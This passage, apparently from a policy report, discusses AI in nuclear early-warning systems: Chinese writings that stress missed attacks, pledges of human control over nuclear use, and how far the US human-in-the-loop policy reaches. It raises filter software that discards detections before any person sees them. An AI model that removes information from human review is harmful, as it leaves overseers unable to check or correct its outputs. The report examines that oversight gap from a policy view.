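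They also cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, or missed attacks. The concern makes sense for a country that fears losing a smaller nuclear force in a first strike, because delay would do it great harm. In the example, raising the harm assigned to delay from 80,000 to 190,000 lowers the threshold for reporting from 20 to about 9.5 percent.

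The survey covers published texts, not operating rules, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would act. Lora Saalman, who conducted it, told an interviewer that Chinese planners also recognize the danger of false positives (Gady 2018, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*). Chinese researchers have also studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. One team proposed combining several radar scans within a gate, which would help with random noise but might still exclude a glider that maneuvered out of the gate. Richter and Tom say that China's system is too secretive to allow a confident conclusion.

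### Official rules on AI in nuclear warning

Official rules mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) notes that a Chinese policy paper a year later returned to a broader promise of human control over "relevant weapons systems," without singling out nuclear ones. By SIPRI's count in 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear use.

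The American policy of 2022 comes closer to covering warning, because it commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An attack report informs that decision, so the policy could require a person to approve the report. It is unclear whether the policy also covers software that removes a detection before anyone sees it. The United States did not publish a new nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is also uncertain whether the policy still stands.

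The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository of AI failures and near misses. If the repository covered warning software, it could include cases where a filter wrongly rejected the detection of a real weapon, but only if someone had kept the detection.
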